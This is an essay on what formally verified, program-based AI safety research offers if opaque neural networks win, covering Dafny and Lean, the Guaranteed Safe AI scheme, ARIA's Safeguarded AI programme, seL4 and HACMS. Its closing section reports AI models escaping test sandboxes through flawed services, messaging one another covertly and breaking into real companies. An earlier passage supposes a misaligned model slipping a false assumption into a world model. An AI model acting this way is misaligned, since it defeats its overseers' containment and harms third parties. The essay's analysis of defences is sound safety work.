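# What program-based AI safety research is worth if end-to-end neural networks win

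## What is program-based safety research, and what would count as neural networks winning?

Program-based AI safety research is the study of AI systems whose knowledge and decision rules are written as explicit code. People can read and test this code, and machines can prove parts of it correct. Today's most capable AI systems are instead neural networks. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the network performs well on the examples it receives. In an end-to-end neural network, the weights compute every decision, with no human-readable program in between. An engineer can inspect every weight and still be unable to tell why the network gave a particular answer.

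AI safety research tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through misuse, error or a goal that differs from what the makers intended. Some researchers prefer explicit programs because they can reason about a program's text, whereas with a network they mostly have to sample its behaviour. They are betting that program-based systems can become capable enough to matter. They lose that bet if the most capable systems stay opaque networks, even if those networks write and use programs. In such a neural-dominated world, the value of the research depends on how much of it relied on the bet and how completely the networks have won.

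### A function that returns the larger of two numbers

One small example is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A function receives two whole numbers, x and y, and must return the larger one, m. A specification is a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must or must not do. For this function it has two conditions:

- m ≥ x and m ≥ y;
- m = x or m = y.

The program returns x if x ≥ y and returns y otherwise. A tester would try it on a few pairs, such as (3, 5) and (5, 3), but infinitely many pairs would remain untested. A proof covers them all by splitting them into two cases. If x ≥ y, the program returns x, which is one of the inputs and at least as large as both. If x < y, it returns y, and the same reasoning applies with x and y swapped. Formal verification puts this kind of proof into a form that a machine can check, and the proof holds for every input the specification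 covers.

A small trusted program, called a proof checker or kernel, does the checking. It accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. Lean is both a programming language and a tool for writing proofs, and MIT lecture notes describe its design, where a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proof terms. A Lean user can therefore accept a proof from a mathematician, a search program or a neural network while trusting only the kernel. Dafny, another language with built-in verification, spares the programmer most of the proof-writing. The programmer puts the specification next to the code, and the tool looks for a proof. A rejection is ambiguous because, according to Dafny's official tutorial, it has two main causes: the code does not match its specification, or the tool is not powerful enough to find the proof.

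Now suppose the programmer writes the function so that it always returns x by mistake. For 3 and 5 it returns 3, which breaks the condition m ≥ y. This is an implementation gap, a difference between what a program does and what its specification requires. A proof that the program meets its specification rules out this gap, because no valid proof exists for the faulty version.

Suppose instead that the code is fine but someone forgot the condition that m must equal x or y. A function that adds the absolute values of its inputs now passes, with a complete and valid proof, and answers 8 when given 3 and 5. The fault lies in the specification gap, the difference between what the specification requires and what people need, which a proof does not close. *Setup & Installation*, a teaching lab for Dafny, makes the same point with x + y + 1 as the wrong answer that passes. But that function meets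 the weakened specification only when neither input is below −1. Given 0 and −5, it returns −4, which is less than 0, so Dafny would reject it.

Larger programs have the same weakness, with more at stake. A specification for a bank transfer might require that the two balances add up to the same total before and after. A transfer of minus 100 pounds meets that requirement but takes money from the recipient. According to the Dafny tutorial, the tool proves that code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

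In Dafny, a block of executable code like the one above is called a "method". When Dafny verifies code that calls a method, it uses only the method's specification, not its body. (A Dafny "function" is a single expression that specifications can use directly, and Dafny does use its body.) This matters for neural networks because the caller's proof is the same whether a person or an opaque model wrote the method's body, provided that the body has its own proof.

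### Research that needs the bet to succeed, and research that does not

Part of the field is architecture-specific. It develops ways for an AI system to do its own thinking in programs, and is fully useful only if such systems turn out to be the capable ones. Its core is program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a stated requirement or fits given examples. Program synthesis is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. With 20 building blocks, and ignoring the rules about which blocks fit together, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ programs that are twelve blocks long. Library learning reduces that number by extracting reusable routines from solved problems. If a system keeps writing "if x ≥ y, return x; otherwise return y", it can store that code as a routine named "max" and reuse it as a single block. If adding five such routines to the original 20 blocks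 shortens a twelve-block solution to four blocks, the search covers 25⁴ candidates, fewer than 400,000.

The standard example is DreamCoder, which Ellis and colleagues presented in *DreamCoder* (2020). *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of program synthesis, divides its repeating cycle into three phases. While "awake", the system searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks, with a neural network proposing likely candidates. In one sleep phase, it moves the common parts of the programs it found into the library as new named functions. In the other, it retrains the network, partly on made-up tasks generated by sampling programs from the library, so that the network learns to use the new functions. Ellis and colleagues applied DreamCoder to classic synthesis puzzles, drawing and building problems, vector algebra and physics. Although it contains a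 neural network, DreamCoder still counts as program-based because what it learns about a subject accumulates in a library that a person can open and read.

Special-purpose languages belong to the same line of work. *MathDSL* (2024) defines a small language for writing concise solutions to mathematical problems and runs DreamCoder on it, together with Stitch, a separate algorithm for extracting library routines. Such a language is worth building when an AI system reasons in it. If the leading systems reason in their weights instead, the language may still be useful to a few specialists, but it does little to make those systems safer.

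Paradigm-independent research has no such dependence. It produces specification languages, provers (programs that search for proofs), proof checkers, and verified components such as a compression library that comes with a proof. Slides from the Lean project (2026) illustrate that these tools depend little on who uses them. According to the project, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean, passed the test suite and proved the result correct. The theorem on the slide is that compressing and then decompressing any data within a stated size limit returns the original. A neural network did the work, and the proof was checked by a kernel, a proof checker of the kind that program-minded researchers have built for their own purposes. Several independent kernels now exist, in C++, Rust and Lean itself, so one can catch an error in another.

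The specification gap exists here too. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so the theorem does not prove that the library compresses anything. Users depend on the test suite or on further theorems for that.

The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. For example, researchers have had language models write probabilistic programs, which are explicit models of some part of the world that include uncertainty. Such a technique could be used in a program-based reasoner or in a checker that monitors a neural network. The useful test for a project is whether its product would still be used if the most capable system were opaque.

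### The Guaranteed Safe AI scheme

The best-known statement of the bet is the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), and the British research funder ARIA has built a programme around similar ideas. The paper's scheme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the system, or one of its outputs, satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be a full proof or something weaker, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm. In one example, the AI system screens and designs genetic sequences. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, the specification requires the system to reject sequences usable for making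 pathogens, and the system must verify that the risk from each sequence stays below a conservative bound.

The function that returns the larger number needed no world model because its specification concerned only inputs and outputs, but a specification about harm concerns outcomes in the world. Every guarantee in the scheme is therefore conditional on the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a property proved relative to the model should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%, even though the proof contains no mistake.

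The paper acknowledges that the specification is hard to write. Requiring that a chatbot never give harmful advice would take a definition of harm that settles disputed cases and a detailed model of what people do with advice. A simpler measure of harm may track real harm in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a powerful system optimises against that measure. The paper answers the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not make an adequate model feasible to build, and on feasibility the paper offers research directions but no demonstration.

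The scheme makes no demand on how developers built the AI system at its centre, and its guarantee would hold even if that system remained uninterpretable. Most of the scheme therefore does not depend on whether neural networks win. The paper also suggests that engineers replace neural networks in deployed systems, or in key modules of them, with verified conventional software. That suggestion is worth less if such software cannot match the networks. Someone who expects networks to win has most reason to look at the narrower products, such as verified sensors, remote kill switches and provably compliant cybersecurity, which according to the paper would bring benefits even if the ambitious version fails.

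### Three degrees of neural victory

Networks can win more or less completely, and each step takes away something that a person or a proof checker could have examined.

At the first degree, networks do the reasoning but deliver programs. The network is opaque, but developers can read the code it writes, test it, and require a proof before running it. At the second degree, networks act directly through tools. They run commands, change files, query databases and send messages, so there may be no finished program to inspect beforehand, only individual actions. At the third degree, networks act directly and the code they write is too large or too strange for people to review. People can then read only the specification they wrote themselves and a checker's verdict.

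Google's account of its own work in April 2026 fits the first degree. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates three quarters of the company's new code, up from a quarter in October 2024, and human developers then review it. But Google's announcement also describes a shift towards increasingly autonomous systems, and other companies are further along. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, as CNA reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The company said it screens every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. That is more than 370 decisions a second, so the screening has to be automatic. What program-based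 research can contribute depends greatly on whether an explicit program or another network does this screening.

The systems of late 2026 therefore fit the second degree. The third has begun in one of its two senses, because code is being produced faster than the people who are supposed to read it can keep up. According to the stock-market filing that Business Standard covered in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the daily volume of code per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 level. These numbers need some caution because, as Infobae noted in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the filing does not define a contribution, and Anthropic acknowledges that no third party has verified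 several of its operating metrics. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the figures, since it sells Claude.

Better evidence on review comes from outside the AI developers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company through 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before they are accepted. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The load on each reviewer had doubled, automated review covered more changes than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which developers had to undo or repair changes stayed flat, so by that measure the lighter review had not yet caused visible damage. The company was unusually keen on AI and set no limits on its use,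 so other firms may be well behind it.

Studies of public code repositories also support this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one that found that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review, and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen. But people seem to work harder at reviewing AI-generated code when they do read it. Another study, of 278,790 review conversations, found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

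None of this shows that a competent engineer with enough time could not follow the code. The problem is that people have run short of time, and formal methods can more easily help with that. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) gives the best example of where they could help. Parallel AI agents at Anthropic wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000. It boots Linux, and nobody was formally verifying it. Stating what a correct compiler must do is far easier than reading 100,000 lines of code. De Moura created Lean and so has an interest in promoting formal verification, but his description of the gap does not depend on that.

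### What would count as a return

Program-based research could still be useful in four ways in such a world, but each benefit counts only if it would not have come about without the research. Software companies have their own reasons to want correct code, and whatever they would have built anyway does not count in favour of safety funding.

Verified infrastructure would count as a return on program-based safety research if it left an opaque AI system, or a person using one, with fewer ways to do harm. Proofs about components can't establish this alone, because the components also have to lie on the routes attackers take, and attacks that would otherwise have succeeded have to fail or become much harder. The proofs also have to describe the actual running machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the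 hardware.

The second possibility is checkable outputs. A network writes code together with a proof that the code meets a formal specification, a task now known as vericoding, and a proof checker's kernel accepts or rejects the proof. To count as a return, this has to work on software that people care about, at a price they will pay, and catch faults that ordinary testing would have missed. Someone also has to write specifications complete enough to rule out wrong answers. For example, if a specification for finding the larger of two numbers only requires the result to be at least as large as both, it allows 8 as the answer for 3 and 5.

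Formal tools for overseeing neural agents apply most directly to the second degree of neural victory. An explicit program sits between the agent and its tools and allows or blocks each action. Its developers would have to show that the rules can express the difference between harmful and harmless actions in real work, that the agent cannot bypass the program, and that the agent remains useful enough under the rules for people to leave them switched on.

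The last candidate is a fallback paradigm, meaning program-based AI that society could turn to if opaque systems prove too dangerous to use or governments forbid them. Its worth is option value, the value of keeping open a choice that may be needed later. That value is roughly the probability that society will want to switch, times the increase in the chance of a usable alternative from starting the research early, times the benefit of having one. If any of the three is low, the product is small. If neural networks dominate, the case for architecture-specific work rests mainly on this option value, because specification languages, provers and checkers can supply the other three returns without program-based AI.

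## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme keep when neural models advanced faster than it expected?

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has already had to decide which parts of this research are worth funding. In 2024 it launched the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme to develop mathematical guarantees for powerful AI systems. Within two years, neural models had improved faster than the programme's leaders expected. ARIA cancelled one part of the programme, moved its funding to another, and changed what most of the guarantees were meant to protect.

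### The plan of 2024

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, is also the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) described a weakness in ordinary safety testing, where evaluators put a finite list of questions to a model and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. A good result gives little assurance about questions outside the list, and users can build the model into other software in ways that nobody tested. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that the probability of unsafe behaviour is at most some stated percentage for every plausible starting condition, even though there may be infinitely many.

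He proposed to get it through a "gatekeeper", a workflow that lets an AI system act in the world only after a checker has accepted a proof about it:

1. Human experts and specially trained AI models write a world model and a safety specification. People review every change to either.
2. A training process adapts a powerful neural network to the task and favours versions that are easy to verify.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the adapted network meets the specification.
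4. A proof checker accepts or rejects the proof, and operators deploy the network only if it accepts.

One of Dalrymple's sample specifications limits the harm that an AI controller adds:

P(someone comes to harm who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Under this rule, a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway does not count against the controller of an electricity grid. The rule also gives no credit for preventing harm, so a controller that saved a hundred people from injury but injured one other person would still have caused the kind of event that the rule limits.

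This plan relied mainly on neural networks. Dalrymple rejected the idea that people could write the world's complexity into an AI system by hand, and he expected AI models to help build the world models and find the proofs. The programme was based on the idea that explicit specifications and proofs could make opaque systems safe to use, so it never depended on the success of systems like DreamCoder, which store what they learn as readable programs.

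Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer an objection. "Scaffolding" addressed the doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. It would give experts such as grid engineers a tool for writing models and specifications, and a language for checking proofs. "Machine learning" addressed the objection that a provably safe system could never compete economically. Its researchers would train a controller that, at least in simulation, had proven safety bounds and still outperformed uncertified rivals. "Applications" would show that a real organisation was willing to run such a system.

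His largest hope was political. He wanted scientists worldwide to agree that the gatekeeper route could make AI risk acceptable in under 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. In his simplified game-theoretic model, the major players could then agree to follow that route, and none would gain by being the only one to abandon it.

### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning track

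ARIA planned to give £18 million, just under a third of the budget, to a single non-profit organisation that would do all the machine-learning work. The call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants to arrange at least £3.6 million more from other sources and to apply by 1 October 2025. ARIA also asked them to predict how their results would improve over two years, allowing for general progress in AI.

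ARIA ended the track because of that general progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think ARIA would probably select no team. He said a dedicated team had lost much of its value because many of the skills it was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default". ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping at once, and Dalrymple agreed, although the application deadline was already close.

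The current programme thesis dates from May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. Frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved the £18 million to tooling. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme turned to making society more resilient. Only the first reason concerns what neural networks can do. The gatekeeper lost its central place partly because governments and companies seemed unlikely to adopt it together, which could have happened even if technical progress had been slower.

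ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page gives a further reason for changing the applications. The agency had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general-purpose chat service. A gatekeeper does much less good when anyone can use an equally powerful system without one, so this demonstration made most sense if developers might keep high-risk AI from the public. ARIA now considers that hypothesis false.

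| Part of the 2024 plan | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding: modelling languages, proof infrastructure, human interfaces | Kept it, renamed it "tooling", widened its scope and added the £18 million |
| Machine learning | Cancelled it before making the main award |
| Applications, first phase | Let existing projects run to their scheduled end |
| Applications, second phase, in areas such as energy and clinical trials | Dropped the planned call and put cybersecurity first |
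| International agreement on gatekeepers | Stopped making it the programme's main route to impact |

### What the larger tooling budget is for

The theory projects look for one mathematical framework that can describe very different systems together. A power grid, for example, involves switches that are either on or off, voltages that vary continuously, weather that nobody can predict exactly, and perhaps a neural network as its controller. Engineers now describe these parts in different mathematical languages. The framework has to include neural networks because a specification for the whole grid must be able to refer to its controller. In August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and seven closed, without indicating whether the closed ones had met their aims.

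The infrastructure work starts from the observation that today's proof tools are designed for human users. Ammann wants a shared database in which many AI agents can work in parallel, each on its own copy, and which can reject any new theorem that lacks a valid proof. She also wants it to store certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check.

Suppose, for example, that a heating controller halves the gap between the actual and target temperatures every minute. The square of the gap then falls to a quarter of its previous value each minute, whatever the starting temperature, so the room must approach the target. A quantity that keeps falling in this way is called a Lyapunov function, and it proves that the system settles without anyone having to simulate every case. Writing one by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid may be hopeless, but engineers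 may be able to train a second network to serve as one. A checker would then test whether it has the required properties. Better neural models make this part of the programme more useful, because they can be used to search for these functions while the checker stays small.

As AI writes more of the proofs, people's work shifts to the specification and the assumptions around it, which the proofs still depend on. ARIA is therefore funding ways for people to write and review these. Such methods might help reviewers spot edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions that they would miss in a long formal text. A monitor could also warn operators when incoming observations no longer match the world model. A smaller strand of social research covers who should decide what risk is acceptable, and how a regulator can know that a proof applies to the system in use.

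Under the 2025 timetable, the machine-learning organisation was to take over maintenance of the open-source tools in late 2027, when the programme ends. ARIA no longer plans to create that organisation, and Ammann lists the tools' long-term maintenance among her unsolved problems.

### Cybersecurity, new leadership and early results

Dalrymple's leading idea in November 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, that now run over the open internet. ARIA's cybersecurity call of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), is broader and offered £20 million for three to six Blue Teams, at roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and one independent Red Team. In each eight-week cycle, the Blue Teams spend six weeks building software and proving security properties of it. The Red Team, which can watch them work,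 then has a week to break it. The last week is for studying the attacks and choosing the next target.

The Red Team's job is to find weaknesses that the proofs don't cover. ARIA names incomplete specifications, attacker models that omit a real route of attack, and trusted parts that rest on assumptions which fail in use. The call also excludes attacks that begin with deception, bad configuration, a compromised supplier or physical leakage from hardware. ARIA uses an estimate that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

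In the same period, Dalrymple handed the programme over to Nora Ammann after almost three years, as ARIA (2026) announced on 30 April. She had worked on it since before its launch, and he stayed on as technical adviser. The team list on the programme page named Ammann as director in October 2026. A later version leaves her out without explanation, although the page still carries the announcement that she was taking over.

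ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, more money and more projects than it first planned. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA kept the call open to further Blue Teams, and its *Safeguarded AI* funding page listed 31 October 2026 as the cut-off for the autumn batch.

Results so far are preparatory, and none yet shows that the tools make a working system safer. The programme page describes no finished component from the eight projects and no Red Team findings. In April 2026, two ARIA-funded theorists, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on how Lyapunov functions for the parts of a system fit together. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced funding for nine application teams. One of them, led by the start-up HASH,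 interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains.

### How much one funder's decision proves

ARIA judged that public money would add little to the machine-learning track because AI companies would produce the skills anyway. Its decision to put more into tooling suggests that it did not expect those companies to supply an adequate toolkit. That expectation could prove wrong if the companies build verification tools too.

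The decision also depended partly on contracts. ARIA already had them with its tooling teams but had not yet chosen anyone for the main machine-learning award, so that award was much easier to cancel. Existing contracts don't explain why tooling received another £18 million, though, so ARIA must have valued that work more highly than before. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, may have influenced the choice of cybersecurity, as she had led HACMS, an American military programme that produced formally verified vehicle software. Dalrymple's stated reasons were that he expected faster feedback in information technology and a growing number of capable attackers.

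The new programme is also less ambitious. In 2024, Dalrymple argued that success in any one area would be valuable, but that success in all three would point to a workable path to safe transformative AI. ARIA has now cancelled the area that was supposed to show that a provably safe AI system could compete with an ordinary one. Most of the new applications give guarantees about software that an attacker might target, and these guarantees don't cover how a powerful AI system will behave. The programme has moved from guaranteeing AI systems towards verified infrastructure and checkable outputs.

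Even this smaller promise is unproven, and ARIA describes the cybersecurity work as a test of a hypothesis. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an open letter inviting applications, Ammann concedes that formal methods have never become practical at scale across the range of software used in industry. ARIA's choice is good evidence that one well-informed funder expects specifications, proof tools and human review to remain useful as neural models improve, but the funded teams still have to find out whether these methods will reduce harm.

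Ammann leaves open how far the approach depends on the AI models it uses. As stated in the cybersecurity call, nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a kernel checks the proof. But the programme also wants AI models to help write specifications and world models, and a kernel can't check whether those match reality. Ammann accepts that the benefit depends on how aligned and reliable the AI models are, and asks whether ARIA should assume that they will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

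Suppose an AI model helps to describe a grid in which two power lines each fail on one day in a thousand. If the model treats the failures as independent, the chance of losing both lines on the same day is one in a million. But if the lines hang from the same pylons and always fail together, the true chance is one in a thousand. A valid proof based on the model's description could therefore understate the risk a thousandfold. The model might leave out the shared pylons by mistake if it is unreliable, or on purpose if it is misaligned. The kernel would accept the proof either way, and only a reviewer who knew about the pylons could catch the error.

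## Does formally verified infrastructure limit the harm an opaque AI system can do?

An AI system usually has to get past other software before it can do something its operators forbid. It may have to leave its test environment, read someone else's password, or take over a stranger's computer. Unless somebody has given it access, on purpose or by mistake, it needs a flaw in that software. Engineers can remove flaws without knowing anything about the AI system that might look for them, and ARIA's turn to cybersecurity relies on this.

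*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives Heartbleed as an example of such a flaw. Researchers found it in 2014 in OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. The library did not check that a request stayed within the block of memory it was supposed to read, so attackers could copy secret keys from a computer without leaving a trace. The missing requirement is that if the block has n cells, numbered from 0 to n − 1, every position i that the program reads must satisfy 0 ≤ i < n. A proof that the program meets this requirement covers every request anyone could send, so neither an amateur criminal nor a neural network with superhuman skill could find a request that exploits this flaw.

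Engineers could likewise prove that a network filter, a program that decides which messages may pass, never lets a message through to an address outside an approved list. How much this helps depends on how many other ways out there are. Suppose an AI agent has ten independent ways out of its environment, each with a 30% chance of containing a flaw it can use. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Verifying one of the ten lowers this only to about 96%, and verifying nine still leaves it at 30%. Engineers do better to redesign the system so that every way out passes through one small component, and then verify that component.

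Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever verify all software. They similarly recommend focusing verification on components that protect the rest, such as operating-system kernels, compilers, cryptographic code and sandboxes, which isolate untrusted programs.

### What the seL4 proof covers, assumes and cost

The best-known verified component is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted access to the machine and controls what every other program may do. (This is unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker.) seL4 is a microkernel, meaning its designers left out everything that could run with fewer privileges, and it has only about 10,000 lines of C code. A program running on it needs a "capability", an unforgeable permit, for each object it uses.

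The seL4 project describes a proof with several layers. The first shows that the C code does what the specification requires and nothing more, which is called functional correctness. For some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the machine code matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler. Further theorems show that, under the specification, a program cannot change data, learn information or block another program's access to resources without authorisation. These theorems also apply to the code, because it matches the specification. Only some processors and configurations have all of these proofs.

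All this took a great deal of labour. According to Fisher and colleagues, the team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine on proof tools and methods. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of C. The same paper gives figures for other verified software:

| Software | Code | Proof | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 lines | 480,000 lines | 13 person-years, without the tools |
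| CertiKOS, which runs several operating systems on one machine | 2,000 lines | 18,500 lines | 1 person-year |
| RockSalt, a sandbox for web browsers | 100 lines | 10,000 lines | under 2 person-years |
| SHA-256/HMAC, code for detecting altered messages | 407 lines | 14,400 lines | not given |
| CompCert, a C compiler | 42,000 lines of code and proof together | | 3 person-years |

These costs date from before AI models could write long proofs, and they are now falling. Verification did find defects that testing had missed. Before the team began verifying seL4's C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects. Verification uncovered another 144. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team finished the correctness proof in 2009. The project is describing its own product, but it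 also reports small defects in every kind of unverified code around the verified code, which makes its claim more believable.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof takes about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on trust (for ARM processors) and leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. It assumes that the hardware works as modelled, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. This last assumption matters for AI, because network cards and the graphics processors that run most neural networks have such access. Engineers have to verify the software that drives these devices, or the proof does not carry over.

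The seL4 confidentiality theorem also does not rule out leaks through timing, although it does rule out leaks through the kernel's own storage. Timing is a side channel, a route by which information leaks through a physical effect of a computation, in this case how long it takes, instead of through its output.

A verified kernel does not make the whole system secure either. Andronick stresses in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that the system's designers also have to set it up correctly. If they give an untrusted agent and a password store write access to the same memory, the kernel will allow both to use it. The seL4 project has a verified tool that reads a written description of who may access what and sets up the machine to match, but if the description grants access by mistake, the tool will grant it too.

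The seL4 project has not verified the versions of seL4 that run on several processor cores at once or use Intel's hardware support for virtual machines, and it has found defects in both. Ordinary data-centre servers depend on both features. The fully proven versions therefore suit a drone or a dedicated security device better than the servers on which large AI companies test their agents.

### HACMS: attackers inside the vehicle

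DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested verified software against professional attackers in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, give the most detail on two aircraft: a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. The attackers, called the Red Team, had the source code and design documents. They were not allowed physical access, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

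The Red Team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. It was able to take control of the quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, using special-purpose programming languages that rule out common memory errors. About 80,000 lines of the new software met the programme's standard. They proved three properties of the whole system:

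- it is memory-safe, so attacks of the Heartbleed kind do not work;
- it discards any message that is malformed or does not come from an authenticated sender;
- any valid message that reaches the quadcopter eventually has its effect on the motors.

An attacker can still jam the radio link, because the third property covers only messages that arrive. After another six weeks, the Red Team had found no way in.

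The second phase is more relevant to AI. The researchers put seL4 on the computer that handled communications and flight plans, and divided it into two compartments, one for the verified, security-critical code and one for Linux, an ordinary unverified operating system, with a camera application. The Red Team received full administrator rights in the Linux compartment, so it could run any software there. It destroyed the camera application during a flight, but in six weeks it could not leave the compartment or disturb the aircraft. The helicopter had a similar arrangement and also withstood the attack, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

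An opaque AI agent with complete control of its sandbox is in much the same position as the Red Team was. The compartment would have held the team even if nobody had known what its members intended, or whether they were attackers at all.

In the third phase, the researchers added a verified "geofence", a monitor that overrides all other software if the helicopter is about to leave a set area. Malware that a technician had loaded, or that came pre-installed in a camera, could not make the helicopter leave that area. The programme ended in 2017. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2021, DARPA invited anyone to try to break into the quadcopter, and Air Force Magazine reported that no one succeeded.

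The before-and-after comparison exaggerates what the proofs alone achieved. The commercial quadcopter had no security to begin with, and the researchers also gave it a new processor, a cleaner design and authenticated messages. Good engineers could have done much of that without formal proofs. The compartment test is stronger evidence because the same attackers targeted verified and unverified software on the same aircraft and compromised only the unverified software.

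AI agents can now search for flaws in greater numbers and for longer than a small team could in six weeks. The extra searching does not help them against a correctly proved property, except by helping them find an assumption of the proof that fails. HACMS did not test two of the most important assumptions, those about physical access and faulty hardware.

### A flaw underneath the verified code

In April 2026, a researcher had Anthropic's Claude search for bugs in the compression library that AI agents had written and verified in Lean, proving that decompression reverses compression. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes giving Claude the code without its theorems or documentation, so that it would not give up if it learned the code was supposed to be correct. Claude set up 16 programs that fed the library malformed files for about 19 hours, nearly 106 million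 runs in all.

Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ software that every Lean program runs on. The flaw affected every version of Lean 4 up to that date, and a fix was awaiting approval when the researcher published. Claude also found that a small malicious file could crash the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

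The result for the library's own code is impressive, but the theorem explains only part of it. The theorem is about whether the original data comes back, while the search was mainly for memory errors, most of which Lean's design already prevents. Writing the library in another memory-safe language, without proving anything, would have given much of the same protection.

CompCert, the verified compiler, gives cleaner evidence. John Regehr, a programming-languages researcher, and his colleagues tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and had reported 325 bugs by 2011. According to Fisher and colleagues, the CompCert bugs were in a part its developers had not yet verified and in its model of the hardware. Regehr's team tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and did not find the errors in its verified core that they found in every other compiler they tested.

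Both cases suggest that once engineers have verified an application, a capable attacker will target the software and hardware beneath it. The most useful remaining flaws are there, and many other applications share those layers. A flaw in the runtime endangers every verified program that runs on it, not just the users of one library.

### The containment failures of summer 2026

In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other failures came to light soon afterwards. These incidents are a fair test of how much verified infrastructure would help, because nobody chose them to argue for or against it.

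OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to several causes. The test environments had no internet connection, but agents in them could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was online. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet, and also used it to leave one another messages. They later found login credentials that people had left exposed online, and exploited other previously unknown flaws at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers to these internal tests. One OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a security incident in early July did not know how serious it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed and failed to act on several warning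 signs.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from a test environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, and got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents to a misconfigured environment. It also describes a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, in which testers deliberately connected Claude Mythos 5 to the live internet and the model took unauthorised actions there.

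| Kind of cause | Examples | Could a proof have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed software | Unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service and at Hugging Face | Yes, if the specification ruled out the behaviour |
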